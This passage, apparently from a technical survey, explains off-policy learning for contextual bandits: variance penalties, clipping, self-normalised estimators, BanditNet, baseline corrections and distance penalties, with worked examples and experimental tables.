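A policy reaches this maximum when all the liked entries contribute equally. The logging policy always reaches it, because all its weights are 1. Swaminathan and Joachims's rule of thumb is to keep λ low enough that the logging policy's objective is negative. For yes-or-no feedback, this limit is therefore exact. Above it, a policy that avoids the logged actions beats every other policy.

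### Why the penalty doesn't limit copying

Suppose a policy class allows a learner to multiply all the weights on the log by the same number s. Without clipping, each entry's contribution is then s times as large, and so are the mean and the standard deviation of the contributions. Both parts of the objective grow in step:

CRM(weights s × w) = s × CRM(weights w)

The learner can always lower a negative objective by increasing s, but if the objective is positive, it does best with s = 0. The penalty therefore determines whether the learner copies the logged actions or avoids them, but not how much probability it gives them when it copies. On the four-entry log with λ = 2, giving each logged action a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 1 yields an objective of −0.5, −1.25 or −2.5, respectively. Even with λ = 2.99, a probability of 1 gives a lower objective than any smaller probability, while with λ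 = 3.01 the learner gives the logged actions zero probability.

The 2015 experiments fit this account. In their paper on the self-normalised estimator, Swaminathan and Joachims report that POEM, which includes the penalty, pushes the probability of every training point with a negative loss towards 1. They write that the variance penalty counteracts propensity overfitting, but that this overfitting also distorts the variance estimate, especially with positive losses. Giving the logged actions less probability lowers both the estimated risk and the penalty when losses are positive, so a larger λ strengthens the incentive to avoid those actions, whereas the two terms oppose each other when losses are negative.

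A learner can rescale the weights only if the policy class and the log let it raise the probability of one logged action without lowering that of another, and move probability to actions that the log doesn't contain. The example site with two articles allows neither, because its log contains many showings of both articles and showing B more often means showing A less often. The penalty could therefore produce a compromise there, with B shown to 55% of visitors when λ was 3.

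Linear softmax policies can't rescale every weight exactly, but they can come close if the contexts have enough features. Two of the four datasets used to test POEM had more features than training items: TMC had 30,438 features for 21,519 items, and LYRL had 47,236 for 23,149. A linear rule can probably treat many of those items almost separately.

### When no logged loss is the worst possible

Graded feedback changes the threshold. If every logged loss is better than the worst possible one, a flexible policy can give larger weights to entries with worse feedback, so that all entries contribute equally to the risk estimate. The variance is then 0 while the estimated risk stays negative, so the ratio of estimate to standard error is infinite and the log-avoiding policy never minimizes the penalized objective.

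However, the policy that wins instead can be worse than a plain copy. Suppose a film service picks one of ten films at random for each of four users, who give their films five, two, five and two stars. On the rescaled loss scale, five stars count as −1 and two stars as −0.25. A policy that repeats the five-star films with probability 0.25 and the two-star films with certainty has these contributions:

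- Five-star entries: 2.5 × −1 = −2.5
- Two-star entries: 10 × −0.25 = −2.5

The policy's estimated risk is −2.5, a value no policy's true risk can take, and its standard error is 0. For any λ above √3 (about 1.7), it has the lowest objective of all policies that can treat the four users separately. The penalty has made the learner favour the films that users disliked, because that lowers the standard error.

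In Maurer and Pontil's original setting, a rule doesn't affect how much each example counts, so its loss has zero variance only when it is the same on every example. With importance weights, a policy can also reach zero variance by giving the data no weight or by weighting good and bad feedback so that they balance.

### What a longer log changes

For the logging policy, the ratio of estimated risk to standard error is

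√n × (size of the mean loss / standard deviation of the losses)

If users like half of 1,000 logged actions, the mean loss is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the ratio of the mean's size to its standard error is about 32. With 100,000 entries, it would be about 316. A given λ is therefore less likely to make the learner avoid the logged actions as the log grows.

A longer log does not prevent the learned policy from copying the logged actions if the contexts remain distinct. Suppose the 1,000 logged actions come from a uniform choice among ten. The log-copying policy has an estimated risk of −5 and a standard error of 0.16. With λ = 9.8, its objective is about −3.4, compared with about −0.34 for the logging policy. The penalty shrinks both estimates toward zero by the same proportion, just under a third, so copying still looks ten times as good.

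Swaminathan and Joachims note that the standard error lies between 0 and about M/(2√n), where M is the cap on the weights and n is the length of the log. The estimate can fall as low as −M. The penalty on copying therefore shrinks as the log grows, but the apparent gain from copying does not.

More data helps prevent copying if contexts repeat or the policy class is small, as in the example with 1,000 inputs. The learner then depends less on the penalty.

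### The theorem's λ and the λ used in practice

The theorem behind CRM implies a λ of at least about 9.8 at 95% confidence, even if the class contains only one policy. For yes-or-no feedback, this λ exceeds the threshold for log-avoidance whenever the log is short or positive feedback is rare. With a click rate of 0.5%, the log needs about 19,000 entries before the logging policy's ratio reaches 9.8.

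The theorem's λ is much higher for a class that can fit every context separately. Even if it contains only deterministic policies, such a class can produce 2^(2n) different patterns of matches on 2n context-action pairs, so the covering number is at least 2^(2n) and λ is at least about 5√n. The threshold also grows in proportion to √n, so a longer log does not bring λ below it. A learner using the theorem's λ would choose a policy that avoids the logged actions unless users liked more than about 96% of them.

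The theorem remains true for both degenerate policies. For the log of 1,000 entries with ten equally likely actions and a cap of 10, its upper bounds on the true risk are at least:

| Policy | Estimated risk | λ × standard error | Last term of the bound | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-avoiding | 0 | 0 | 209 | 209 |
| Logging policy | −0.5 | 2.5 | 209 | 211 |
| Log-copying | −5 | 25 | 209 | 229 |

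All three bounds are correct but useless, because no policy's risk can exceed 0. The log-avoiding policy has the lowest bound only because the theorem adds no penalty for uncertainty when an estimate has no matching log entries.

Researchers use much smaller values of λ. Maurer and Pontil set it to 2.5 in their simulation with 500 rules. Their guarantee for penalised learning would require about 15 for that many rules at 95% confidence, and their bound for one rule fixed in advance would require 2.7. The smallest value that Swaminathan and Joachims tried was a millionth of their calibrated λ. On a log with a threshold of 32, that would be about 0.00003, or practically no penalty. They don't report which values they selected, so it is unclear how strong the penalty was in the experiments where POEM beat plain IPS.

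Choosing λ by IPS estimates on held-out entries probably guarded against log-avoidance. A policy that also avoided the held-out actions would have scored 0, the worst possible estimate when losses are negative, and so would have scored worse than almost any other candidate. The check is weaker against copying, because a policy that overweights similar actions in the held-out log can get an estimate that is too good there too.

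### Variance on the log and variance under the logging policy

A log-avoiding policy can have a large variance that the log doesn't show. Suppose it picks one unlogged action for each of the four users with certainty. Before anyone drew the log, each of its weights had a 10% chance of being 10 and a 90% chance of being 0. The variance of such a weight is

0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9

On the log, all four weights are 0, so their sample variance is also 0. Even a deterministic policy fixed in advance would miss all four entries in about 66% of logs.

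For a policy fixed in advance, the sample variance is a good substitute for the true variance when the log is long. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the overall cost of the substitution as relatively small. Maurer and Pontil prove that, for values between 0 and 1, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than

√( 2 ln(1/η) / (n − 1) )

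with probability at most η. With 1,000 entries, a largest weight of 10 and η = 0.05, this allows a gap of about 0.77 in the standard deviation of a policy's contributions. Now take a deterministic log-avoiding policy whose actions users would like half the time. The true standard deviation of its contributions is about 2.2, while the sample value is 0. The gap is almost three times what the bound allows, because the learner picked the policy after seeing which actions to avoid.

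A penalty can avoid this blind spot by using the logging policy's known probabilities for actions that the log doesn't contain. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, do this for deterministic policies and rewards between 0 and 1. Their penalty is a constant β times the largest of three quantities, two of which are

sample deviation = (1/n) × √( sum of 1/p² over the entries where the policy's action matches the log )

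population deviation = (1/n) × √( sum over all entries of 1/π0(π(x_i) | x_i) )

Here π(x_i) is the action the candidate policy would choose in context x_i. The third quantity is a correction that stays below the population deviation unless some of these probabilities are smaller than 1/n. In the example with 1,000 entries and ten actions, the population deviation is 0.1 for every deterministic policy, so a policy that avoids the logged actions is now penalized too. The log-copying policy gets a larger penalty because its sample deviation is 0.32.

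The sample deviation reaches 0.1 when a policy matches 100 entries, the number a policy fixed in advance would match on average. Matching up to 100 liked entries therefore incurs no larger penalty than matching none, and it improves the estimate, so the log-avoiding policy is never the best choice. A flexible learner can still choose which entries to match. For β above about 32, its best option is to match exactly 100 of the 500 liked entries and none of the others, which gives an estimated reward of 1 and a mean weight of 1. The theorem requires a β of at least about 59 here, even for a very simple class. Its guarantee also depends on a measure of the class's complexity, so it isn't useful for a class that can fit every context.

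Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that collects its own data and updates its policy after each round. Their penalty measures how far the clipped weights lie from 1, their expected value without clipping, instead of from their average on the log:

average over entries of ( min(w, M) − 1 )²

The penalty is 0 for the logging policy and 1 for a log-avoiding policy. The objective also multiplies each loss by the clipped weight minus 1, so on the four-entry log the log-avoiding policy has an estimate of +0.75 and the logging policy has 0. The log-avoiding policy is therefore worse than the logging policy on both parts of the objective, whatever the strength of the penalty.

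But this penalty is still computed only from logged actions. A policy could keep each logged action's probability at 0.1 and put the remaining 0.9 on a single other action. Its weights on the log would all be 1, so its estimate and penalty would equal the logging policy's, even though the variance of its weights under the logging policy is 7.2.

Penalizing unlogged actions isn't enough if the estimator counts missing feedback as high reward. Wan and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of rewards. Their penalty depends on how likely the logging policy was to take the candidate policy's action in each logged context, and on the share of contexts where it would never take that action. If the logging policy chose actions uniformly at random, every deterministic policy gets the same penalty. But for each reward level, their basic estimator adds up weighted observations of rewards below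 that level. A policy that never chooses the logged action has no such observations, so its estimated mean reward is the highest possible. It would be selected at any penalty strength if the policy class were flexible enough to contain it. Their guarantee assumes a class of limited complexity.

### When the cap on the weights is too low

Unlike the variance penalty, clipping limits how much the learner can gain by copying the log. Once an entry's weight reaches the cap M, raising the probability of the logged action further doesn't change the objective. On the four-entry log with M = 2, this happens when the logged action's probability reaches 0.2. The estimate is −1.5 whether the learner stops there or copies the log completely, and the objective doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability goes. The learner still starts avoiding the logged actions at λ = 3, because the cap shrinks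 the estimate and the standard error by the same factor.

A low cap can also keep a learner from choosing a clearly better action. On the site that shows B to 10% of visitors, suppose the cap M is 3. The weight on B reaches the cap when the new policy shows B to 30% of visitors. Showing B more often than that doesn't raise the estimated clicks from B, but showing A less often still lowers the estimated clicks from A. With unlimited data and no variance penalty, the learner therefore stops at 30%, with a click rate of 8%, although always showing B would give 15%.

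Jin and colleagues object to clipping because it can bias the estimate of the best policy. A pessimistic learner should do well whenever the log covers the best policy well, but with that bias it may not. Girard and colleagues show that, for losses between −1 and 0, the bias is at most the variance of the weights divided by M − 1, where M is the cap. The bias is therefore small for policies close to the logging policy. They raise the cap as data accumulates so that the bias shrinks.

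The cap Swaminathan and Joachims suggest, the ratio of the largest to the smallest propensity, can be too low. If the logging policy chooses uniformly, the ratio is 1. On the four-entry log, a cap of 1 gives the logging policy, the log-copying policy and every policy in between the same estimate, −0.75. The largest possible weight on that log is 10, the inverse of the smallest propensity, so the estimates are unbiased for every policy only if the cap is at least 10.

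## Self-normalised estimates and baseline corrections

A learner that minimises IPS can gain by raising or lowering all its weights together, and the variance penalty doesn't prevent this. A small change to the estimator does. The self-normalised estimator divides the weighted sum of losses by the total weight instead of the number of log entries:

SN(π) = ( sum over i of w_i δ_i ) / ( sum over i of w_i )

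The self-normalised estimate is the IPS estimate divided by the mean weight. Multiplying every weight by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the estimate stays the same.

### A weighted average of the logged losses

The self-normalised estimate weights each logged loss by its entry's share of the total weight. The shares sum to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average and must lie within the range of the logged losses. On the four-entry log, the log-copying policy gets −0.75 instead of −7.5, and the policy that keeps the three liked actions but changes user 3's gets −1. IPS gives these two policies the same estimate. Adding a constant to every loss raises every policy's estimate by that constant, so the choice of zero on the loss scale no longer affects which policy is chosen. The log-avoiding policy has a total weight of 0, so its estimate is undefined.

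The estimator can also have much lower variance than IPS. For a policy that always shows article B, the self-normalised estimate is the click rate among the logged showings of B. If the site showed B to 10% of 1,000 visitors and B's click rate is 15%, self-normalisation reduces the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.6 percentage points. With a click rate of 90%, it would reduce the error from 9.0 to 3.0 points, because most of the error in IPS would then come from how often the site happened to show B. Swaminathan and Joachims cite a 1995 finding by Hesterberg that self-normalisation tends to help when the weights fluctuate more than the losses.

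The price is some bias, which is easiest to see in a log with one entry. The single weight cancels, so every policy that could have chosen the logged action gets the logged loss as its estimate. On average, this is the logging policy's risk and not the candidate's. In longer logs the bias shrinks. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, prove that it is at most

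M × (6 Var(w) + 2 √Var(w)) / n

where M is the range of the losses. For the policy that always shows B, this gives 6 percentage points with 1,000 visits and 0.06 with 100,000.

The estimator is also consistent: it approaches the true risk of any fixed policy as the log grows. The average of w × δ approaches the risk and the mean weight approaches 1, so their ratio approaches the risk. The mean weight is only guaranteed to approach 1 with full support. Suppose the site never shows article C, and a policy shows C to 99% of visitors and B to 1%. Its mean weight approaches 0.01, and its self-normalised estimate approaches B's click rate, as if the policy always showed B. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that a learner can exploit this by moving its policy to the edge of the range that the logging policy covers, or beyond it.

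For evaluation, London and colleagues recommend self-normalisation as a default because it needs no tuning. In their simulations of ranked lists, it had the lowest error of the practical methods once the log reached 10,000 entries. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports that self-normalisation reduced error in some simulations with very large weights, changed it little in others and increased it slightly in a third group.

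### Norm-POEM

Norm-POEM, from Swaminathan and Joachims's second 2015 paper, is POEM with the self-normalised estimator in place of IPS. It learns the same kind of softmax policy and still adds a variance penalty, but a ratio needs a different variance formula. The error of the estimate is

SN(π) − R(π) = ( sum of w_i (δ_i − R(π)) ) / ( sum of w_i )

For a fixed policy, each term of the upper sum is 0 on average, so the sum of their squares estimates the variance of the whole sum. Putting SN in place of the unknown risk, and treating the total weight as if it were constant, gives

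V_SN = ( sum of w_i² (δ_i − SN)² ) / ( sum of w_i )²

The learner minimises SN plus a penalty proportional to √V_SN. As in POEM, it caps the weights and tunes the cap and the penalty strength on held-out data.

The theorem behind POEM's penalty doesn't apply to self-normalised estimates, because it concerns averages of independent terms and each entry's contribution to a self-normalised estimate depends on the total weight. London and Sandler leave the estimator out of their learning bound for this reason. The case for Norm-POEM's penalty therefore rests on an approximation for fixed policies and on its performance in experiments.

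### Shifting the losses

Swaminathan and Joachims tested Norm-POEM on the four labelled datasets they had used for POEM. They trained each method twice on the same logs, once with all losses positive and once with all losses negative. Each table entry gives the average number of wrong labels per test item, followed in brackets by the learned policy's mean weight on the training log.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
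|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM, positive losses | 2.059 (0.274) | 5.441 (0.028) | 17.305 (0.000) | 2.399 (0.175) |
| POEM, negative losses | 1.200 (1.782) | 4.520 (5.352) | 2.152 (2.802) | 0.914 (1.230) |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 1.058 (0.981) | 3.881 (0.840) | 2.079 (0.941) | 0.799 (0.945) |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 1.045 (0.981) | 3.876 (0.821) | 2.072 (0.938) | 0.799 (0.945) |
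| Norm-POEM without the penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |

With positive losses on TMC, POEM learned a policy that put almost no probability on the logged answers. It got 17 of 22 labels wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. The logged answers were mostly right, with about 3.4 wrong labels each, so a policy that reversed every logged label would get about 18.6 wrong. POEM probably learned something close to this, because its policies decide yes or no on each label separately, and reversing every logged label is a sure way to avoid the logged answers.

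Norm-POEM's results hardly depend on the shift. The small differences presumably come from the optimiser, since the two objectives differ only by a constant.

The comparison with positive losses understates how well POEM performs in normal use, because its instructions specify losses between −1 and 0, as a reviewer of the paper pointed out. With negative losses, Norm-POEM's loss is still lower than POEM's on all four datasets, by 13% on Scene, 14% on Yeast, 4% on TMC and 13% on LYRL.

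The Yeast results behind the average vary widely. In their reply to the reviewers, Swaminathan and Joachims listed all ten runs, each with its own logging policy. Norm-POEM lost the fifth run, with 4.359 wrong labels against POEM's 4.206, although they wrote that it won every run. It won by more than one label per item in the five runs with the best logging policies, and in the other five the difference was between −0.15 and +0.31. POEM's results varied little with the logging policy, so Norm-POEM seems to have made better use of good logs.

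The last row of the table shows that self-normalisation isn't enough on its own. Without the variance penalty, the learner's loss on TMC rose from 2.072 to 3.609, which is worse than the logging policy's. On the other three datasets the penalty made little difference.

### One well-rated entry is enough

The self-normalised estimator also has a degenerate minimiser. Lawrence and colleagues prove that a policy gets the best possible estimate if it gives any probability above zero to at least one of the best-rated logged outputs and none to any lower-rated logged output. The estimate is a weighted average of the logged ratings, so it equals the best rating exactly when all the weight lies on outputs with that rating, whatever the total weight.

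On the four-entry log, suppose a policy gives user 1's liked action a probability of 0.01 and the other three logged actions a probability of 0. Its weights are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and its self-normalised estimate is −1. Its estimated variance is 0 because the only entry with any weight has a loss equal to the weighted average. Norm-POEM's objective is therefore −1 at any penalty strength, the same as for the sensible policy that keeps all three liked actions. If the users would have disliked everything the log doesn't contain, the true risk would be −0.75 for the sensible policy and −0.0025 for the degenerate one.

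The mean weight of 0.025 reveals the problem with this policy, but a slightly different policy can have the same problem and a mean weight of 1. This happens if the policy gives each of the three liked actions a probability of 0.133 and avoids the disliked one. The weight is spread evenly over three entries, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single user either. Yet for each of those three users, the policy picks an untried action 87% of the time.

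The same failure can occur in much longer logs. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the right output has a loss of −2 and any other has −1. A log of 100,000 random entries contains the right output for about 95 of the inputs. Suppose a policy gives the right output for one of these inputs and, for each of the other 999, an output that never appears with that input in the log. Its estimated risk is −2 with an estimated variance of zero, although its true risk is about −1.

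With graded feedback, fewer logged outputs share the top score. If a translation service logs quality scores between 0 and 1, perhaps only one translation in the log has the top score. A policy then gets the most favourable estimate by giving zero probability to every other logged translation, including those that scored almost as well. Lawrence and colleagues object to this and to the lack of control over where the freed probability goes. It may go to translations worse than the logged ones, which would make the new system worse than the old one.

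Self-normalisation thus removes the reward for repeating poor actions, but it leaves open how much probability the logged actions should get in total.

### What keeps learners away from this solution

A degenerate minimiser does harm only if training reaches it. Lawrence and colleagues note that early stopping can prevent training from reaching it. The engineer checks the policy on separate data during training and stops when it no longer improves.

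The route that training takes also matters. When an algorithm lowers the self-normalised estimate in small steps, it pushes each logged action up or down in proportion to

(the entry's share of the total weight) × (SN − δ_i)

Training makes actions more likely if their feedback is better than the current average, and less likely if it is worse. Starting from uniform choice on the four-entry log, the algorithm therefore raises the probabilities of the three liked actions and lowers that of the disliked one, rather than moving towards the policy that keeps user 1's action at 0.01. But the updates shrink as the estimate approaches −1. Suppose the policy has a separate score for every user and action, and training uses very small steps and no penalty. By the time the probability of user 3's disliked action has fallen to 0.1%, the liked actions have risen only to about 29% each. The estimate is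 then −0.999 and can barely improve, although most of the probability is still on actions that nobody tried.

Shared parameters are another obstacle, because a linear policy uses the same ones in every context and so usually can't keep a few excellent entries and drop all the others. The variance penalty also helps as long as the remaining entries have different losses, because V_SN is larger when the weight is concentrated on fewer of them. This may be why the penalty mattered so much on TMC, where 22 labels allow about 4 million possible answers and the log contains at most four for each item. LYRL also has more features than training items, but its four labels allow only 16 answers, so far fewer are untried.

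### BanditNet

Norm-POEM has to process the whole log at every step, which is impractical for large neural networks. Engineers train these networks with stochastic gradient descent, which updates on small batches, as stochastic POEM does. Joachims and colleagues prove that processing log entries one at a time cannot give an unbiased gradient of the self-normalised estimate.

Their method, BanditNet (2018), avoids the ratio. If the best policy's mean weight S* were known, a learner could minimise IPS among the policies with that mean weight, since dividing by a fixed number doesn't change the order. The standard technique for such constraints, a Lagrange multiplier, turns this into an IPS problem with a constant b subtracted from every loss:

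minimise (1/n) × sum over i of w_i (δ_i − b)

Nobody knows S* or the matching b in advance, so BanditNet searches for it:

1. Choose a list of values for b and train one policy for each with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
2. Compute each trained policy's mean weight and self-normalised estimate on the training log.
3. Keep the policy with the lowest self-normalised estimate.

Raising b never lowers the mean weight. When losses are 0 or 1, the policy found by the search avoids the wrong logged answers at b = 0 and copies the whole log once b exceeds 1.

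Joachims and colleagues used BanditNet to train a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, where plain IPS had done worse than the logging policy, which misclassified about 49% of images. BanditNet's test error was 13% with the smallest log and 8.2% with the largest, which matched a network trained on the full labels. They tried nine values of b from 0.65 to 1.05 and used no variance penalty. Values from 0.8 to 1.0 worked well, and results were worse outside that range.

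The BanditNet experiments also tested setting b to the learned policy's own expected loss, a common choice in reinforcement learning. For the best policies this was between 0.083 and 0.130, far below the range that worked. The result is surprising, because a small gradient step on the self-normalised estimate has the same direction as a step on shifted losses with b equal to the current estimate. A policy can be at an ordinary minimum of both objectives only if b equals its self-normalised estimate or if small changes to the policy no longer affect its mean weight. BanditNet's success with b near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence for minimising the self-normalised estimate directly. The estimate worked for choosing among policies trained on another objective.

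A high b probably helps because it implicitly treats actions missing from the log as having a high loss. With b = 0.1, a right label has a shifted loss of −0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, so training mainly pushes the network away from wrong labels without indicating which of the other nine is right. With b = 0.9, the shifted losses are −0.9 and 0.1, and training mainly pulls the network towards right labels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this shift, with rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, to get their better result on the same photographs. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, which trains ensembles of decision trees, also describes subtracting a constant from the rewards as critically important in its experiments.

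### The baseline with the lowest variance

Adding b back after the weighting turns BanditNet's objective into an estimate of risk, with b as its baseline:

IPS_b(π) = b + (1/n) × sum over i of w_i (δ_i − b)

This version assigns a loss of b, instead of zero, to every action the log doesn't contain. It is unbiased for any b fixed in advance, because the expected mean weight is 1 and the two terms containing b cancel on average. It is also the doubly robust estimator with a constant loss model. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) point out that BanditNet, baseline-corrected IPS and this doubly robust estimator all have the same gradient when they use the same constant. They conclude that the important choice is the value of b.

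They derive two answers. The baseline that minimises the variance of the estimate is

b* = E[ (w² − w) δ ] / E[ w² − w ]

The other minimises the variance of the gradient, which determines how erratic the training steps are. It is an average of the losses, with each entry weighted in proportion to ‖∇π(a | x)‖² / π0(a | x)², where ∇π(a | x) is the change in the action's probability per unit change in the parameters. An analyst can estimate both baselines from the log. Joachims and colleagues had thought the usual variance-optimal baseline of reinforcement learning could not be used here, because it requires new data from the policy in training. Gupta and colleagues avoid this requirement by averaging over the logging policy's choices.

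They tested both baselines on simulated recommendation data with linear softmax policies, averaging over 32 runs. When each step used the whole log, the learner with b* reached about the same final performance as the self-normalised learner, but faster, and plain IPS had lower final performance. With batches of 1,024 entries, the second baseline had the lowest gradient variance and produced clearly better policies than BanditNet and IPS at every learning rate they tried.

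For evaluation, b* had the lowest error in every simulated setting, though self-normalisation was often about as accurate. On logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 10.8% with b*, 11.1% with self-normalisation, 11.4% with the doubly robust estimator and 12.8% with IPS. The first three differ by far less than their standard deviations of nearly 4 percentage points, so this test doesn't show which of them is most accurate.

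A later proof explains why b* should win eventually. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare the self-normalised estimate with IPS_b when b is the policy's true risk R. The difference is exactly

SN − IPS_R = ( average of w_i (δ_i − R) ) × (1 − S) / S

where S is the mean weight. The first factor and 1 − S both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible next to the error of either estimate. In a long log, self-normalisation therefore behaves like a baseline equal to the policy's risk. Since b* is by definition the best constant, it can do no worse. The gap in variance is

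Var(w) × (R − b*)² / n

For the policy that always shows B, b* equals R and the gap is zero. For the policy that shows B to 55% of visitors, R is −0.105 and b* is −0.16. Over 1,000 visits, the standard error is 2.13 percentage points with IPS, 2.01 with self-normalisation, and 1.99 with b*. The advantage can be larger when the new policy differs more from the logging policy.

Estimating b* from the same log as the risk adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the bias from self-normalisation does. Estimating b* on a separate part of the log avoids this added bias. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a stable, convenient default for very small logs.

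### Why the proof does not settle learning

The 2026 theorem applies to a single policy fixed in advance, with bounded weights and a log long enough for the mean weight to settle near 1. But a learner chooses its policy after seeing the log, and a flexible class contains policies whose mean weight is far from 1 however long the log is. Swaminathan and Joachims's consistency proof also covers only one policy at a time.

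The four-entry log shows what can happen when a learner minimises these estimates. The third column uses a baseline of −0.5 for every policy, and the last column uses a b* estimated separately for each policy.

| Policy | Self-normalised | IPS, b = −0.5 | IPS, estimated b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (logging policy) | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Log-copying | −0.75 | −3.0 | −0.75 |
| Keep the three liked actions, change user 3's | −1 | −4.25 | −1 |
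| User 1's liked action with probability 0.01, no other logged action | −1 | −0.51 | −1 |

With the estimated b*, the sensible policy ties with the degenerate one, as it does under self-normalisation. Both policies put weight only on entries with a loss of −1, so the estimated baseline is also −1 and the correction term is zero. The lowest-variance baseline therefore does not protect against Lawrence and colleagues' degenerate solution.

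The fixed baseline of −0.5 gives the worst estimates, two of them impossible, but it is the only one of the three methods that ranks the sensible policy first without a tie. It penalises the policy in the last row for leaving liked actions unused, because every untried action counts as −0.5. Here, as in Aouali and Sakhi's comparison on large recommendation datasets, the methods that evaluate policies more accurately are not necessarily more useful for learning them.

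A fixed baseline works only if it separates good feedback from bad, and a single constant often can't do that when the best achievable loss varies between contexts.

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) studies a family of estimators ranging from IPS to self-normalisation, and uses the data to choose a point between them. A learning objective built on this family keeps the regret bounds of an earlier method, which limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one in its class. The objective also found better policies in simulations.

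## Other safeguards: distance penalties, smoothed weights and missing actions

Self-normalisation and baselines change how logged actions count towards an estimate, but a policy can still score well while mostly choosing actions that are not in the log. A learner can limit this by staying close to the logging policy, whose performance can be measured from the log.

### Distance from the logging policy

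London and Sandler derive a penalty of this kind from PAC-Bayesian theory, which treats a policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules. For each visitor, the system draws a rule from Q and follows it. The analyst fixes a second distribution over the rules, P, before seeing the log. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, the average of ln(Q/P) over rules drawn from Q, measures how far Q is from P. It is 0 if the two are equal.

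With losses between −1 and 0 and a floor τ on the propensities, every Q satisfies the following bound at once, with probability at least 1 − η:

R(π) ≤ IPS_τ(π) + √( 2 (IPS_τ(π) + 1/τ) C / τ ) + 2C / τ

C = ( KL(Q, P) + ln(n/η) ) / (n − 1)

The theorem behind CRM penalizes every policy for the size of the whole class, whereas this bound penalizes each policy only for its own distance from P. The analyst can use the logging policy as P because it existed before the log, and its distance penalty is then zero.

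This changes how the bound ranks the degenerate policies. Take the earlier log of 1,000 entries, where the logging policy chose uniformly among ten actions and users liked half the results. Any rule fixed in advance had a chance of 10^−1000 of matching every entry. In a typical log, P therefore gives the matching rules a total probability of about 10^−1000 or less, so a policy made up only of such rules has a KL divergence of at least about 1,000 × ln 10, or 2,303. A fixed rule had a chance of 0.9^1000 of missing every entry, so a log-avoiding policy has a divergence of at least about 105. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bounds are:

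| Policy | Estimated risk | KL divergence | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | −0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Log-avoiding | 0 | at least 105 | at least 7 |
| Log-copying | −5 | at least 2,303 | at least 56 |

On this log, the CRM theorem gave the log-avoiding policy the lowest bound. Here the logging policy has the lowest bound, and the log-copying policy has by far the highest. All three bounds are still above 0, the worst possible loss. The log would need about 10,000 entries before the logging policy's bound fell below 0.

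To turn the bound into a training objective, London and Sandler use softmax policies and let P and Q be normal distributions over the parameters, centred on the logging policy's parameters θ0 and the new parameters θ. The KL divergence then grows with the squared distance between the centres, which suggests minimising

IPS_τ(θ) + c × ‖θ − θ0‖²

where c is a constant to tune.

The distance penalty also applies when a policy moves probability to actions that are not in the log. If no feature vector is longer than B, the KL divergence between the logging policy's and the new policy's action probabilities is at most 2B × ‖θ − θ0‖ in every context. Keeping the parameters close to θ0 therefore keeps the probability of every action close to its value under the logging policy, whether or not the log contains that action. A policy that avoids the logged actions must have different parameters from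 the logging policy, so it is penalized even though all its weights on the log are 0.

In London and Sandler's tests, the distance penalty led to better policies than the usual penalty on parameter size, ‖θ‖², at all seven strengths they tried, from a millionth to 1. As they increased the strength, performance fell to the logging policy's level with the distance penalty and to the level of uniform choice with the parameter-size penalty. The distance penalty lost its advantage as they made the logging policy more uniform, and it did worse than the parameter-size penalty when the logging policy was worse than uniform choice. They consider that last case unlikely in practice, because a company could have deployed the uniform policy instead.

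The method needs the logging policy's parameters. A company may have lost them, or they may belong to a different kind of model. London and Sandler therefore also trained a softmax policy to predict the logged actions and used its parameters as θ0. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the probability of a correct label only from 0.555 to 0.546. They still used the true propensities in the weights.

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, tested an objective that adds two terms to the distance penalty, one for the bias from limiting the weights and one for variance. It performed the same as London and Sandler's simpler objective, which suggests that the distance penalty accounted for most of the penalties' benefit in that test.

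### Penalties that sum over all actions

Some penalties that involve a distance still depend only on the logged entries. Distributionally robust CRM, from Faury and colleagues, scores a policy by its worst estimate over all reweightings of the log that are close to equal weighting. If the analyst measures closeness by chi-squared divergence and allows only small changes, this worst estimate is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it amounts to CRM's variance penalty. Like that penalty, it doesn't penalize a log-avoiding policy, whose estimate is 0 under any reweighting because every entry contributes 0.

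A penalty that sums over all actions in each logged context includes the missing ones. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) proposes one such penalty, the "pseudo-loss".

PL(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of [ sum over a of π(a | x_i) / π0(a | x_i) ]

and minimise IPS(π) + β × PL(π). The pseudo-loss is at least as large as the average squared weight that the policy would have if someone redrew the logged actions, so a low value guarantees a low variance. It also adds the fixed amount β / π0(a | x) to the loss of each action. The whole problem then becomes ordinary classification with a different cost for each answer, and any existing program for that task can solve it. The variance penalty doesn't split up this way, and it requires policies whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters.

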